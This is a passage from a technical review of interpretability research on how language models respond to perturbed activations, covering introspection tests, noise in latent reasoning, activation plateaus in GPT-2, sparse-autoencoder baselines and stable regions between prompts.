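Other experiments found almost no response to random vectors. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector to one of ten tokens in a single layer and asked three models to name the altered token or answer "none". The added vectors were three to six times as long as the activation. When the tokens were labelled with digits, the models named the right one in 48% to 84% of cases with concept vectors. With random vectors of the same length, they did so in 0.8% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 6.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and none for Gemma-3-12B, and they named any token about as rarely as when nothing had been changed. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 21.1 percentage points, while random noise of the same length raised it by 0.24.

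The experiments differ in how many layers and tokens they disturbed, but this may not explain their different results. Fornasiere and colleagues found that disturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than disturbing all of them, and that most models reached 90% accuracy even with three-token sentences. The form of the question may matter more. Zou and colleagues told their models to look for a concept vector and let them answer "none", whereas Fornasiere and colleagues had theirs choose between two sentences, which requires only that one seem slightly more disturbed than the other. When the disturbance was weak, Olmo3.1-32B often answered "neither" although this was not an option, so Fornasiere and colleagues could measure its ability only by comparing the scores of the two permitted answers.

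Rubin and colleagues also didn't let their model answer "none". When they added random vectors at layer 6, it picked the right sentence out of nine 32.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for concept vectors. Both rates are well above the 11% expected by chance.

Comparing a random vector with a concept vector of the same norm may also be unfair. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) argues that the random vector disturbs the model less, and therefore adjusts the random vector until its effect on later computation is equally large. Without that adjustment, a model might report the concept vector more often simply because that vector disturbed it more.

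### Noise in an activation that the model reads back

*NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) tested five open models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. Normally a language model turns its last activation into next-token probabilities, picks a token and feeds that token's vector into the first layer. Here, the models skipped picking a token for up to eight steps and fed the last activation itself back in, before writing an answer. Jerge and Evans added Gaussian noise to this activation after the first pass. They measured the noise relative to the activation's norm and tried ratios from 0 to 50.

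In all five models, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve. It was fairly stable at low ratios, then fell steeply and levelled off near random guessing. At a ratio of 0.2, accuracy was still within 2% to 5% of normal.

A ratio of 0.2 turns the activation by about 11 degrees. In the earlier example with 50 active features, noise of this size would change a typical feature's reading by only about 2% of an active feature's strength, so the small loss of accuracy is expected. A ratio of 50 turns the activation by about 89 degrees, which leaves almost nothing of the original direction.

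Unlike a push in a middle layer, this noise passes through every layer, which gives the model more opportunity to counteract it, and it leaves the activations for the question undisturbed. But the models had not learned to read their own last activations as input. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, produced unusable text at every noise level, so Jerge and Evans fed back its first-layer activation instead. The curves therefore reflect both the noise and the unusual input.

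In a follow-up on grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0% without noise and 72.0% in a single run with noise at a ratio of 0.2. When Jerge and Evans took a majority vote over five runs, accuracy was 76.4% without noise, 78.2% at a ratio of 0.2 and 77.8% at 0.5. The vote can hide errors in individual runs, so the voting results do not show that a single run would tolerate a ratio of 0.5 equally well.

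### Why steady accuracy does not prove error correction

Jerge and Evans suggest that when noisy runs reach the same answer, the model is in a stable attracting basin, and that the steep fall in accuracy may be a phase transition. An S-shaped accuracy curve can also arise without either. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) derives one from a simple model in which noise reaches the final scores through a linear map. Suppose the correct answer leads its closest rival by a margin Δ, and the noise adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation s to the difference between their scores. The correct answer then stays ahead with probability

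P(correct) = Φ(Δ/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is a third of the margin, the answer survives in 99.9% of cases. If s is half the margin, it survives in 97.7%, and if s equals the margin, in 84%. The score difference becomes steadily noisier from the start, but accuracy barely moves until the noise is comparable to the margin. No layer needs to correct anything. The easy questions of Fornasiere and colleagues presumably have large margins, which would produce a long flat stretch in the same way.

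Accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change, because some wrong answers become right and some right ones become wrong. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) repeated noisy runs of a GPT-2 model that, like the models in *NoisyCoconut*, reasons in activations instead of words. At a noise setting of 0.5, its accuracy was 41.9%, compared with 42.3% without noise. Yet in 11% of the cases tested, repeated runs gave both right and wrong answers, which never happened without noise. At a setting of 1, accuracy fell by only three points, but 28% of cases gave both.

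At a ratio of 0.2, the five noisy runs in *NoisyCoconut* all gave the same answer to only 31% to 53% of the grade-school maths problems, depending on the model. Noise probably did not cause all of this disagreement. Voting over five runs without noise also improved accuracy, so those runs must have differed too.

Random changes to activations have measurably weakened some models' refusals of harmful requests, so a small average change in behaviour does not mean that every behaviour stays the same.

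## GPT-2 small: random pushes from real and artificial activations

A model's answers give little information about how its internal response grows as a push gets longer. In July 2024, Heimersheim and Jake Mendel measured this growth in GPT-2 small and described activation plateaus in an interim report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. Heimersheim ran the experiments and wrote the report, with advice from Mendel.

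The experiments grew out of a theory about superposition. Interference between features passes from layer to layer unless something removes it, and the errors can build up. Mathematical models of computation in superposition therefore include a form of error correction, such as a threshold below which a reading has no effect.

Heimersheim derived two predictions from this. A small push away from a real activation should barely change the output. A push along a feature's own direction should start to change the output at a shorter length than a random push, because it moves that feature's reading across the threshold.

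### Two starting points

To test the first prediction, Heimersheim altered the last token's activation where it enters the second of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Some pushes started from real activations, which the model had computed from text, and others from artificial ones, which were random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. All the pushes went toward other random vectors from that distribution.

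Heimersheim ran each test with both additions and rotations. The additions used between 0% and 100% of the direction, scaled to the norm of the starting activation. The rotations ranged from 0 to 180 degrees.

When the rotation started from real activations, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40 degrees, whereas it began to rise immediately when the rotation started from artificial ones. The additive version showed the same contrast. Heimersheim also mapped the output over the plane through three real activations and found a plateau around each.

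### How far 40 degrees is

Suppose that activations are centred on zero and vary equally in all directions, as in the example with 4,096 dimensions. For an activation with norm N in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the standard deviation along any direction is N/√768, or N/27.7. Rotating the activation by 40 degrees moves it by 2 sin(20°) · N, or 0.68N, which is about 19 standard deviations.

Nineteen standard deviations is only about half the usual distance between two activations. Two independent draws from the same distribution are typically 1.41N apart, which is 39 standard deviations along the line that joins them.

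GPT-2's real activations violate both assumptions. First, they are not centred on zero. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), which used the same layer and the same kind of text, reports a typical activation norm of about 56 and a mean distance of about 40 between the starting activation and the target of a push. That distance would be about 79 if the activations had no component in common.

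Two vectors of length 56 that lie 40 apart form an angle of about 42 degrees. If they lie about 50 apart, which is Heimersheim's figure, the angle is 53 degrees. By this estimate, rotating one activation 40 degrees toward another covers between three quarters and nearly all of the angle between them. The plateau is therefore more remarkable than the 40-degree figure alone suggests, since 40 degrees would be less than halfway if typical activations were at right angles.

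Second, variance differs between directions. A distance of 40 between independent draws implies a total variance of about 800, half the squared distance. If one direction held half of that variance, the standard deviation along it would be 20, and a 40-degree rotation (a move of about 38) would be about two standard deviations in that direction. If the other 767 directions shared the rest equally, the same move along one of them would be more than 50 standard deviations. Heimersheim's covariance-matched pushes favour high-variance directions, so the figure of 19 describes them poorly.

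### What the artificial starting point controls for

Something about real activations must explain why KL divergence starts out flatter for random pushes from them than for pushes from artificial activations. Random pushes are nearly at right angles to any direction that later layers use, and KL divergence starts out quadratic. These two effects could produce a flat start from a real activation, but they should also appear when the push starts from an artificial one, because the push directions come from the same distribution and the later layers are identical.

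The shape of a KL curve is still misleading on its own. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed the activation just before GPT-2 turns it into scores for the next token. No layers remained to correct the push, yet the KL divergence again stayed low and then rose sharply. They therefore relied on the L2 distance between the activations after the final layer.

Measured this way, the "plateau" is a gentle slope. The distance rises linearly at first, at a rate that varies between pushes, and then more steeply. For pushes from real activations toward random ones, the slope departed from its initial value by more than 10% at an average push length of about 15, and the rise was steepest at about 26.

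Giglemiani and colleagues found the same contrast between starting points when they measured L2 distance instead of KL divergence. They made 1,000 pushes from each kind of starting point and recorded how long each push had to be before the L2 distance passed 20. Pushes from real activations generally had to be longer than pushes from artificial ones.

The artificial activations are an imperfect control because they match the mean and covariance of the real ones, but not how they cluster or which combinations of features they contain. Heimersheim conceded that, strictly speaking, the result shows only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations unlike its usual ones. The theory predicted this, but other theories may predict it too.

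### Would any well-trained model have plateaus?

Lawrence Chan, whose comment on the report came up earlier, raised this objection. Chan argued that correct behaviour and linear features are enough to produce plateaus, with or without superposition.

Chan's example was a model answering a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after seeing five worked examples. A different set of examples produces a slightly different activation but doesn't change the correct answer. To answer correctly, the model must therefore give similar outputs for nearby activations. Training doesn't require this around activations that no text produces, so we have no reason to expect plateaus there.

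Chan concluded that the experiments were a useful check of the method but did not test superposition, and suggested using the method to check SAE features.

Heimersheim replied that the experiments had assumed superposition and looked for error correction. The open question was how GPT-2 manages to be insensitive, and Heimersheim considered three answers:

- The probabilities might change without changing the top answer, because its lead is large. Heimersheim doubted that the KL divergence would then behave as it did.
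- The late activations might change, but the last normalisation or the conversion to probabilities might hide the change. Against this, Heimersheim cited a test that moved the push from the second layer to the twelfth. The difference between pushes toward real and toward random activations disappeared.
- A push in an early layer might cause a smaller disturbance in later layers when the starting activation is an ordinary one. Heimersheim thought this the most likely, and the L2 curves supported it.

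The test at the twelfth layer is weaker evidence than the L2 curves. It compared two types of direction, whereas Giglemiani and colleagues found that the step shape itself can appear in a KL curve even when no layers are left.

Heimersheim concluded that some kind of error correction is still necessary, though it need not be the kind in the superposition models. Any network whose nonlinear functions respond only above a threshold might have some error correction. This is compatible with Chan's argument, which gives a reason for training to produce plateaus but doesn't specify the mechanism.

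The two accounts differ on combinations of features that never occur in text. If the layers clean up each feature separately, any sum of a few features should have a plateau, including these unfamiliar combinations. If GPT-2 is robust only where training required it, they might not have one.

### Pushes toward other real activations

To test the second prediction, Heimersheim needed feature directions but did not want to rely on an SAE. Heimersheim instead used the difference between the starting activation and another real one, calling it a "poor man's" feature direction. Such a difference contains far fewer features than a random push affects. Heimersheim estimated a couple of hundred, about half of them with a negative sign.

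Pushes toward real activations changed the output sooner than pushes toward covariance-matched random ones, in both the additive and the rotation version. Heimersheim also tested blends of one real target with two random ones, recording the angle at which the KL divergence reached 0.5. Of these directions, the output was most sensitive to the one toward the real target. However, the test covers only two ways of departing from the real direction in a 768-dimensional space. If that direction combines a few hundred features, there should be many other ways to change their proportions without losing sensitivity.

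The result depends on which random directions are used for comparison. The same problem had affected two other experiments from that spring.

### Autoencoder errors and random errors of equal length

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstructions of them. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced each activation with a random point as far from the original as the reconstruction was. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities more than the random points did, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. Changing only the activation's norm to match the reconstruction's had almost no effect, so the direction of the error had to be responsible.

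The theory of error correction offers an explanation favourable to SAEs. If an SAE has found GPT-2's features but misjudges their strengths, its errors lie along feature directions and would cross thresholds that a random error of equal length does not reach. If this were right, a reconstruction should almost always do more damage than a random point. But when Gurnee compared them on individual tokens, many reconstructions did only about as much damage as the average of 500 random points, while many others did far more.

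Gurnee also suspected that the comparison was flawed. If activations use only half the dimensions of their space, and the other half have little effect on the model's output, then a random error has about half its squared length in dimensions that barely matter. KL divergence is roughly quadratic for small changes, so this error would have about half the effect of an equally long error within the useful dimensions. That gives a factor of 2, close to the smallest gap that Gurnee measured. A factor of 4.5 would require about 78% of the dimensions to have little effect.

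Jack Lindsey reported a related test on a four-layer transformer in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer and picked tokens for which a given feature was active. Lindsey then either removed the feature (ablation) or doubled its strength, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. After comparing this damage with that from random perturbations of the same size, Lindsey concluded that feature directions have an unusually strong influence on the output. But Lindsey, too, called isotropic noise a weak baseline, because SAE directions probably lie in the dimensions that matter most.

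Ablating a feature moves the activation as far as doubling it does, in the opposite direction, but ablation had a much larger effect. Giglemiani and colleagues note in their account of Lindsey's work that even weakening features had almost as strong an effect as removing them. Removing what is already present in an activation evidently has a different effect from adding more of it, and this difference turned out to matter for Heimersheim's directions as well.

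### Which random direction is a fair comparison?

Daniel Lee and Heimersheim took up the problem in *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*. They noticed that the first report's directions partly subtracted the original activation. If a is the original activation and t is the target, a push that goes a fraction α of the way gives

a + α(t − a) = (1 − α)a + αt

At α = 0.3, every feature of the original activation is 30% weaker, whatever the target is. A push along an SAE direction or an isotropic random direction does not weaken the original's features like this. Lee and Heimersheim compared five directions to separate the effect of weakening the original from the effect of adding the target. In the table, r is a real activation from other text and g is a covariance-matched artificial one.

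| Direction | Definition | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | a random direction, every orientation equally likely | no |
| Artificial difference | g − a | yes |
| Real difference | r − a | yes |
| Artificial mixture | g₁ − g₂ | no |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | no |

Each mixture is the difference between two activations unrelated to the original. If activations are sums of features, a mixture of real activations is also a sum of features, some with a negative sign.

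Lee and Heimersheim ran a much larger experiment than Heimersheim's first one. Halfway through the network, they perturbed the activation at every token in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens. The pushes were up to 101 long, while two real activations at that depth are about 82 apart on average. For each direction, they averaged the KL divergence over all tokens.

Directions that subtracted the original activation had a larger effect than the corresponding mixtures, and the artificial mixture had a clearly larger effect than isotropic noise. Isotropic noise is therefore an unusually mild perturbation, and a direction can look special just because it is compared with that noise.

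However, there was hardly any difference between the two mixtures. The apparent advantage of pushing toward real activations rather than artificial ones nearly vanished when neither direction subtracted the original. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the first report expressing less confidence in its results on sensitive directions, because the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference. The note did not withdraw the plateau result, which compares starting points and uses the same method to choose directions from each.

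But subtracting the original activation cannot fully explain why one direction was more powerful than the other, because both directions in Heimersheim's first comparison subtracted it. Heimersheim also found real targets more powerful in the rotation version, where subtracting the original from the target doesn't change the path, because only the part of the direction at right angles to the original counts. A rotation by θ keeps the same share of the original, cos θ, whatever the target.

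It may matter that a push toward a real activation ends at a point that text can produce, while a push along a mixture does not. But the new baselines rule out a simple inference from the old result, because the difference between two unrelated real activations should also be a sum of features, and GPT-2 was hardly more sensitive to it than to an artificial mixture.

The new baselines also made Gurnee's result less puzzling. When Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test, SAE reconstructions again did much more damage than isotropic errors of equal length. But the reconstructions' effect was generally similar to that of the two mixtures, and halfway through the network it nearly matched that of the artificial mixture. In other layers, it was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, which they could not explain.

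They then pushed along individual SAE features that were inactive in the text. All of these directions had a larger effect than isotropic noise, but only some had a larger effect than the artificial mixture. Features from SAEs that use fewer features per activation had stronger effects. This might mean that such SAEs find directions that matter more to GPT-2, or only that their directions lie closer to those in which activations vary most.

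Some SAEs seem to benefit from the model's insensitivity. "End-to-end" SAEs are trained to preserve the language model's output rather than the activation itself. Compared with those of ordinary SAEs, their reconstructions tend to lie farther from the original activation but change the output less. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the errors of end-to-end SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. They suspected that part of the error lies outside the region that activations normally occupy, where GPT-2 barely responds. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has described the activation accurately.

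All these comparisons use averages. In Lee and Heimersheim's individual curves, the mixtures usually had larger effects than isotropic noise, but the pattern was less clear than in the averages. Later tests handled the baseline problem differently. For instance, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared feature directions with mixtures of those same directions.

### Activations assembled from SAE directions

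Researchers can also use an SAE to build artificial activations that are more realistic than random draws. If an activation is just a sum of independent features, a new combination of SAE directions with realistic strengths should behave like a real activation. Giglemiani and colleagues called this the "bag of SAE latents" hypothesis. A latent is one of the SAE's directions together with its strength.

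At the layer they studied, about 21 SAE directions were active in an activation. The strongest accounted for about half of their combined strength and the next for only about 10%. Giglemiani and colleagues replaced all the active directions with others, kept their strengths, and tried three ways of choosing the replacements:

- at random;
- with a match in frequency, so that each replacement was active about as often in text as the direction it replaced;
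- with a match in frequency for the strongest direction and a match in angle for the others, so that each formed about the same angle with the strongest direction as before.

They first used these synthetic activations as targets. Starting from a real activation, they moved toward the target in 100 steps of length 0.5 and recorded the step at which the L2 distance after the final layer rose fastest. In separate runs, they divided the whole path to the target into 100 equal steps, which removes the effect of differences in distance. The table gives the averages, based on 1,000 pushes per type of target in the main runs.

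| Target | Steepest rise, in steps of length 0.5 | Steepest rise, as a share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 52% |
| Random vector with the same mean and covariance | 52.5 | 65% |
| SAE directions, chosen at random | 51.3 | 55% |
| SAE directions, matched for frequency | 49.6 | 57% |
| SAE directions, matched for frequency and angles | 43.5 | 56% |

When perturbations were measured in steps of fixed length, only the synthetic activations with matched angles came close to behaving like real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues took this as evidence that relationships between features matter, so a bag of latents is not enough to describe an activation.

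The last column weakens this argument. Once distance is no longer a factor, all three types of synthetic activation are within two percentage points of one another, and even the randomly chosen combinations do as well as the matched ones. Matching the angles evidently helped largely because it put the targets closer to the starting activation. All three types are still much closer to real activations than the random vectors are, so SAE directions capture something that the mean and covariance miss.

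For real targets, the output changed fastest about halfway to the target, usually between 30% and 70% of the way. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that the target acts as noise on the original activation up to about 30%, and that the original acts as noise on the target beyond 70%. Random targets had to make up a larger share of the blend before the output changed as fast.

### Synthetic activations lack the plateau

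Using the synthetic activations as starting points gives stronger evidence against the bag of latents. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed them toward random activations and again recorded when the L2 distance passed 20. Real activations had the most pronounced plateaus. Synthetic activations with matched angles had plateaus about as pronounced as those of random vectors with the right mean and covariance, and synthetic activations matched only for frequency had less pronounced ones.

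Errors in the SAE could have caused this, since its directions describe real activations only approximately. To check, Giglemiani and colleagues passed real activations through the SAE and started from the reconstructions, which still had plateaus. The SAE's directions can therefore describe points that have a plateau when the directions and their strengths come from a real activation. Changing which directions occur together was enough to remove the plateau.

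The loss of the plateau is a problem for the idea that later layers clean up each feature separately. A filter that ignores weak readings should work for any small set of strong features, whichever they are. The earlier calculation with 50 active features relied on the same assumption. The loss fits better with Chan's view that a model is robust around the kinds of activation that training produced.

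A filter for individual features is still defensible. The calculation assumed that active features are nearly at right angles, but in GPT-2's real activations the average cosine between two active SAE directions was about 0.29, compared with a typical overlap of about 0.04 between two random directions in 768 dimensions. Active features therefore interfere with one another far more than the calculation assumed, and training may have arranged the common combinations so that this interference does little harm. The synthetic activations did not reproduce the angles between all pairs of directions, so they may have contained interference that the filter could not remove.

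Either way, the result is evidence against treating an activation as a sum of independent features, where any feature can occur with any other. It isn't evidence against sums of features in general, because the reconstructions were also sums of SAE directions. The independent-features view leaves out which features occur together, at what strengths and at what angles.

The experiment also changed the activations more than the test Heimersheim had proposed in the first report. Heimersheim had predicted plateaus around real activations with a couple of SAE features added or removed, whereas Giglemiani and colleagues replaced all of the roughly 21 active directions at once. A plateau might survive the smaller change, which is also closer to how researchers steer a model by adding a single feature.

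## From one prompt to another: stable regions and the layers that produce them

Each plateau that Heimersheim found in GPT-2 small surrounds a single activation. Researchers then moved an activation in small steps from its value in one prompt to its value in another and recorded when the output changed.

A random push may do little because it is nearly orthogonal to the few directions to which a model responds. The path from one prompt to another must have a component along at least one of those directions, because the output is different at its end. If the output still barely changes along the first part of the path, near-orthogonality can't be the reason.

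### Two prompts that differ in their last word

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran this experiment on two families of open models, OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). Let A and B be the last token's activations after the first layer in two different prompts. While the model processes the first prompt, the experimenter replaces A with

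A + α(B − A)

where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the activation is B. Let F(X) be the last token's activation after the final layer when X stands in for A. The change in the output is then the L2 distance

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Janiak and colleagues calculated this distance at 50 evenly spaced values of α and divided each result by d(1), so every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

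One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very". The model's most probable next token is "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. Only the last token differs, and a token cannot affect those before it, so the activations at all earlier positions are the same in both prompts. At α = 1 the model therefore gives exactly the second prompt's output.

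In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for this pair was nearly flat at first, then jumped, then was nearly flat again as the activation approached B. The curves for two other pairs with different predictions had the same shape. The gap between the logits of the two competing predictions changed similarly, so the conversion to probabilities did not create the flat stretches.

Another pair was "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". This time the distance rose in an almost straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions with a sharp boundary between them, while similar prompts share a region.

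The straight line is weaker evidence than the jump. Inside a stable region the output should change little in total, but the curve doesn't show this because dividing by d(1) makes it end at 1 whether the two final outputs are close together or far apart.

The shape of the path could also cause some of the jump. Halfway along a straight line between two activations of equal length at right angles, the activation is only 71% as long as at the ends, and its direction turns twice as fast. The blocks respond mainly to direction, so this alone might make the output change faster in the middle. But the effect is small. If the output simply followed the rescaled activation, the steepest slope of the curve would be about 1.3, compared with 1 if the output changed at a constant rate. Some pairs in Qwen2-0.5B had slopes above 10, fast enough to complete the whole change within a tenth of the path.

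### What makes two prompts similar

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning, but their examples also fit a narrower reading, that the regions may correspond only to differences in what the model predicts next. In one of their dissimilar pairs, the prompts end in "to call her" and "to call him". These phrases are close in meaning, but the model continues the first with "mom" and the second with a full stop.

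They also sorted a larger set of prompt pairs in Qwen2-0.5B by their steepest slope. When the slope was below 1.2, both prompts consistently ended in the same token, and when it was above 10, they ended in different tokens. One low-slope pair consisted of a prompt ending in "And when the" and another ending in "how much I am in the", which have little in common except the word "the". After one layer, the last token's activation presumably still reflects mostly the token itself. The regions at this depth may therefore separate tokens that lead to different predictions, rather than prompts with different meanings.

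The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs of prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suspect that more capable models make finer distinctions even between very similar prompts.

### Model size and training

To see whether the jump was typical, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The earlier tokens in these pairs also differ, so at α = 1 the model combines the last token of one prompt with the context of the other, and its output need not match that of either prompt.

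The median curve was sharper in larger models of both families. A median curve can also look sharper just because the jumps of different pairs occur at the same α, so Janiak and colleagues measured the steepest slope of each pair separately. These slopes also increased with model size.

Before training, when the models' weights were random, the curves were close to straight lines. They became steeper as training went on, and the steepening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. An untrained model has the same number of dimensions, the same nonlinear functions and the same normalisation steps as the trained one, so stable regions must come from training rather than from these features alone.

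Steeper curves could mean that a model has more regions or that its existing boundaries are sharper. Janiak and colleagues looked at flat slices of activation space, each passing through three real activations. They coloured every point by how closely its output resembled the outputs at those three. In the untrained OLMo-7B, the colours blended smoothly. During training, patches of solid colour appeared and the borders between them narrowed. There were also hints in some slices that a region had split in two, so training may both add regions and sharpen boundaries.

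Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and did not explain why. The exception may not apply to every Gemma model, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

### Stable regions and polytopes

Researchers had already divided activation space in another way. In an MLP block that uses ReLU, a flat surface separates the inputs that switch a neuron on from those that leave it off. Together, the neurons' surfaces divide the space into a huge number of cells, known as polytopes. Inside a polytope the block is exactly linear, so its output can change quickly, but only at a steady rate.

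Janiak and colleagues compared stable regions with polytopes in Qwen2-0.5B. The model's MLP blocks have smooth gates instead of neurons that are strictly on or off, so the researchers used the sign of each gate as a substitute. They counted how many of the last layer's 4,864 gates had different signs at the two ends of a path. Usually hundreds or thousands did, although the path seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions. They concluded that a stable region is much larger than a polytope. They call the count a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed, because it covers only one layer and misses any gate that flips and then flips back.

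The count also doesn't show where along the path the gates flipped, because it compares only the two ends. By the last layer, the activation has already gone through the jump, so most of the gates may have flipped together there, leaving few polytope boundaries in the flat stretches. Counting the flips at every step would show whether this happened.

### Which parts of the model create the plateaus

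In October 2025, Matthew Shinkle and Heimersheim published a series of tests on GPT-2 Large, a model with 36 layers, to find out where plateaus come from. Their prompts again differed only in the last token. They interpolated along an arc and adjusted the length separately, so that the activation did not become unusually short in the middle. They measured its position between the two prompts as

relative distance = ‖x − x_A‖ / (‖x − x_A‖ + ‖x − x_B‖)

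Here x is the activation recorded at a later layer, and x_A and x_B are the activations that the two original prompts produce at that layer. The relative distance is 0 at the first prompt and 1 at the second.

They first recorded this distance after each layer. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary steeper from one layer to the next, so the pattern develops gradually across the layers rather than arising in a single layer or in the final conversion to probabilities.

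Next, Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded only at the last layer and varied the layer at which they interpolated. The earlier they interpolated, the sharper the boundary was. This could have been because there were more layers between the interpolation and the recording, or because the early layers did most of the sharpening. To separate these explanations, they kept the number of layers in between fixed and moved both the interpolation layer and the recording layer through the network. Plateaus appeared even late in the network, and larger gaps between the two layers made them sharper. Early layers sharpened them more than late ones, but all the layers seemed to have the same kind of effect.

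A weak effect in each layer can build up quickly. Suppose each layer moves an activation at position x between the two prompts to position 3x² − 2x³. The ends (0 and 1) and the midpoint stay where they are. One layer moves an activation only from 0.4 to 0.35, but four layers move it to 0.10 and six to 0.002. After six layers, the curve of final position against starting position has a slope of about 11 at the midpoint, compared with 1 if the layers left every position unchanged.

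### Freezing the attention and MLP blocks

Both types of block could in principle produce plateaus. An attention block turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so a token whose score is much lower than the others gets a weight near zero, and one whose score is much higher gets a weight near one. Suppose there are two tokens, and the difference between their scores rises steadily from −6 to 6. The weight of one token rises from 0.2% to 5% over the first quarter of this path, then from 5% to 95% over the middle half.

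Shinkle and Heimersheim tested each type of block by replacing its output at every layer with the average over all the interpolation steps. A block frozen this way adds the same vector at every step, so it can't contribute to a plateau. Freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus entirely, while freezing the attention blocks had little effect on the curves.

In this experiment, plateaus depend on how the MLP blocks respond, and attention alone does not produce them. But the set-up gives attention a small role, because only the last token changes and everything the attention blocks read from other tokens stays the same. Attention might matter more if the experiment altered many tokens at once, as in the noise experiments of Fornasiere and colleagues.

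LayerNorm was another possible cause of the plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large in which other researchers had replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation and then trained the model further. The curves were almost the same, so a model can have plateaus without LayerNorm. But this version started from a model trained with LayerNorm, and its MLP blocks may have taken over some of LayerNorm's role. In the ordinary model, LayerNorm may sharpen the boundaries, because activations are shorter near a boundary and a change of fixed length therefore changes their direction more.

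### Sensitivity along the path

Finally, Shinkle and Heimersheim calculated the Frobenius norm of each MLP block's Jacobian at every step, as a measure of the block's average sensitivity. The norm peaked at the boundary, where the activations also took their largest steps. The peak was narrower in deeper layers because earlier layers had already moved most of the interpolated activations close to those of one of the two prompts, leaving only a few steps near the boundary.

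Shinkle and Heimersheim also counted how many MLP neurons switched on or off at each step. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth function called GELU, so they treated a neuron as on if its output was positive. More neurons switched at the boundary than elsewhere, even after they divided the count by the distance the activation had moved. This suggests that many polytope boundaries lie close together at the boundary of a stable region. It also supports the suspicion that many of the gate flips in Qwen2-0.5B happened at the jump.

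All of these tests used GPT-2 Large, and the published curves come from a few example pairs of prompts. Results from Qwen2-1.5B give some support to the gradual build-up over layers. When Janiak and colleagues interpolated after the seventh of its 28 layers instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. Finlayson and colleagues, who used Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, report that their observations agree on the role of the MLP blocks. The neuron counts and the tests without LayerNorm have no such support.

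### Do later layers remove a deviation or outgrow it?

Relative distance can plateau even if later layers remove none of the deviation. Suppose two prompts have activations 50 apart after the first layer, and an experimenter moves one of them by 5 toward the other, so the relative distance is 10%. Later layers then add very different vectors for the two prompts, until their activations are 500 apart. If the deviation of 5 stays in the residual stream unchanged, the relative distance falls to 1%, which appears as a plateau in the plot.

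In this example the MLP blocks do not respond to the deviation. To cancel it, they would have to add a vector pointing the opposite way. Freezing the MLP blocks would destroy the plateau whether they normally cancel the deviation or not, because frozen blocks can't cancel a deviation or push the two prompts' activations apart.

The Jacobian could help to tell these cases apart. If a block's Jacobian is near zero, the block adds nearly the same vector with or without the deviation, so the deviation passes through. If the block cancels a small deviation completely, its Jacobian multiplies that deviation by −1, which is a strong response. The low sensitivity that Shinkle and Heimersheim measured on plateaus doesn't establish that the blocks let deviations pass through, because it is low only relative to the boundary, and an average over all directions can hide a strong response in a few of them.

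If a deviation stays the same size while later layers make the rest of the activation larger, a sensitive enough test would still detect it. This fits the result of Rubin and colleagues, whose classifier could locate random pushes from activations at later tokens. Their result is also consistent with later layers removing part of the deviation, because a classifier can work with a weak trace.

### Layers that oppose the previous layer

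Some layers do write vectors that cancel part of what is already in the residual stream. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that each pair of layers adds, which they call contributions, and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens. If layers only added new information or reinforced old information, the cosines should be zero or positive.

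The average cosine between the contributions of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4. Layers farther apart showed no such opposition. If two neighbouring contributions are equally long and their cosine is −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first, and the rest of the second is at right angles to the first.

Patrawala and colleagues first compared these values with those expected by chance. The cosine of two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/64, so their threshold for a correction, a cosine of −0.1, is more than six standard deviations below zero.

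This null model is too lenient because real contributions are not spread evenly over all dimensions. In the layers with the most correction, 500 to 800 principal directions account for 80% of the variance in contributions. For a stricter comparison, Patrawala and colleagues measured the cosine between one layer's contribution and the next layer's contribution at a different token. These cosines averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The threshold is therefore about three standard deviations below the average, and a typical correction of −0.2 is about six below it.

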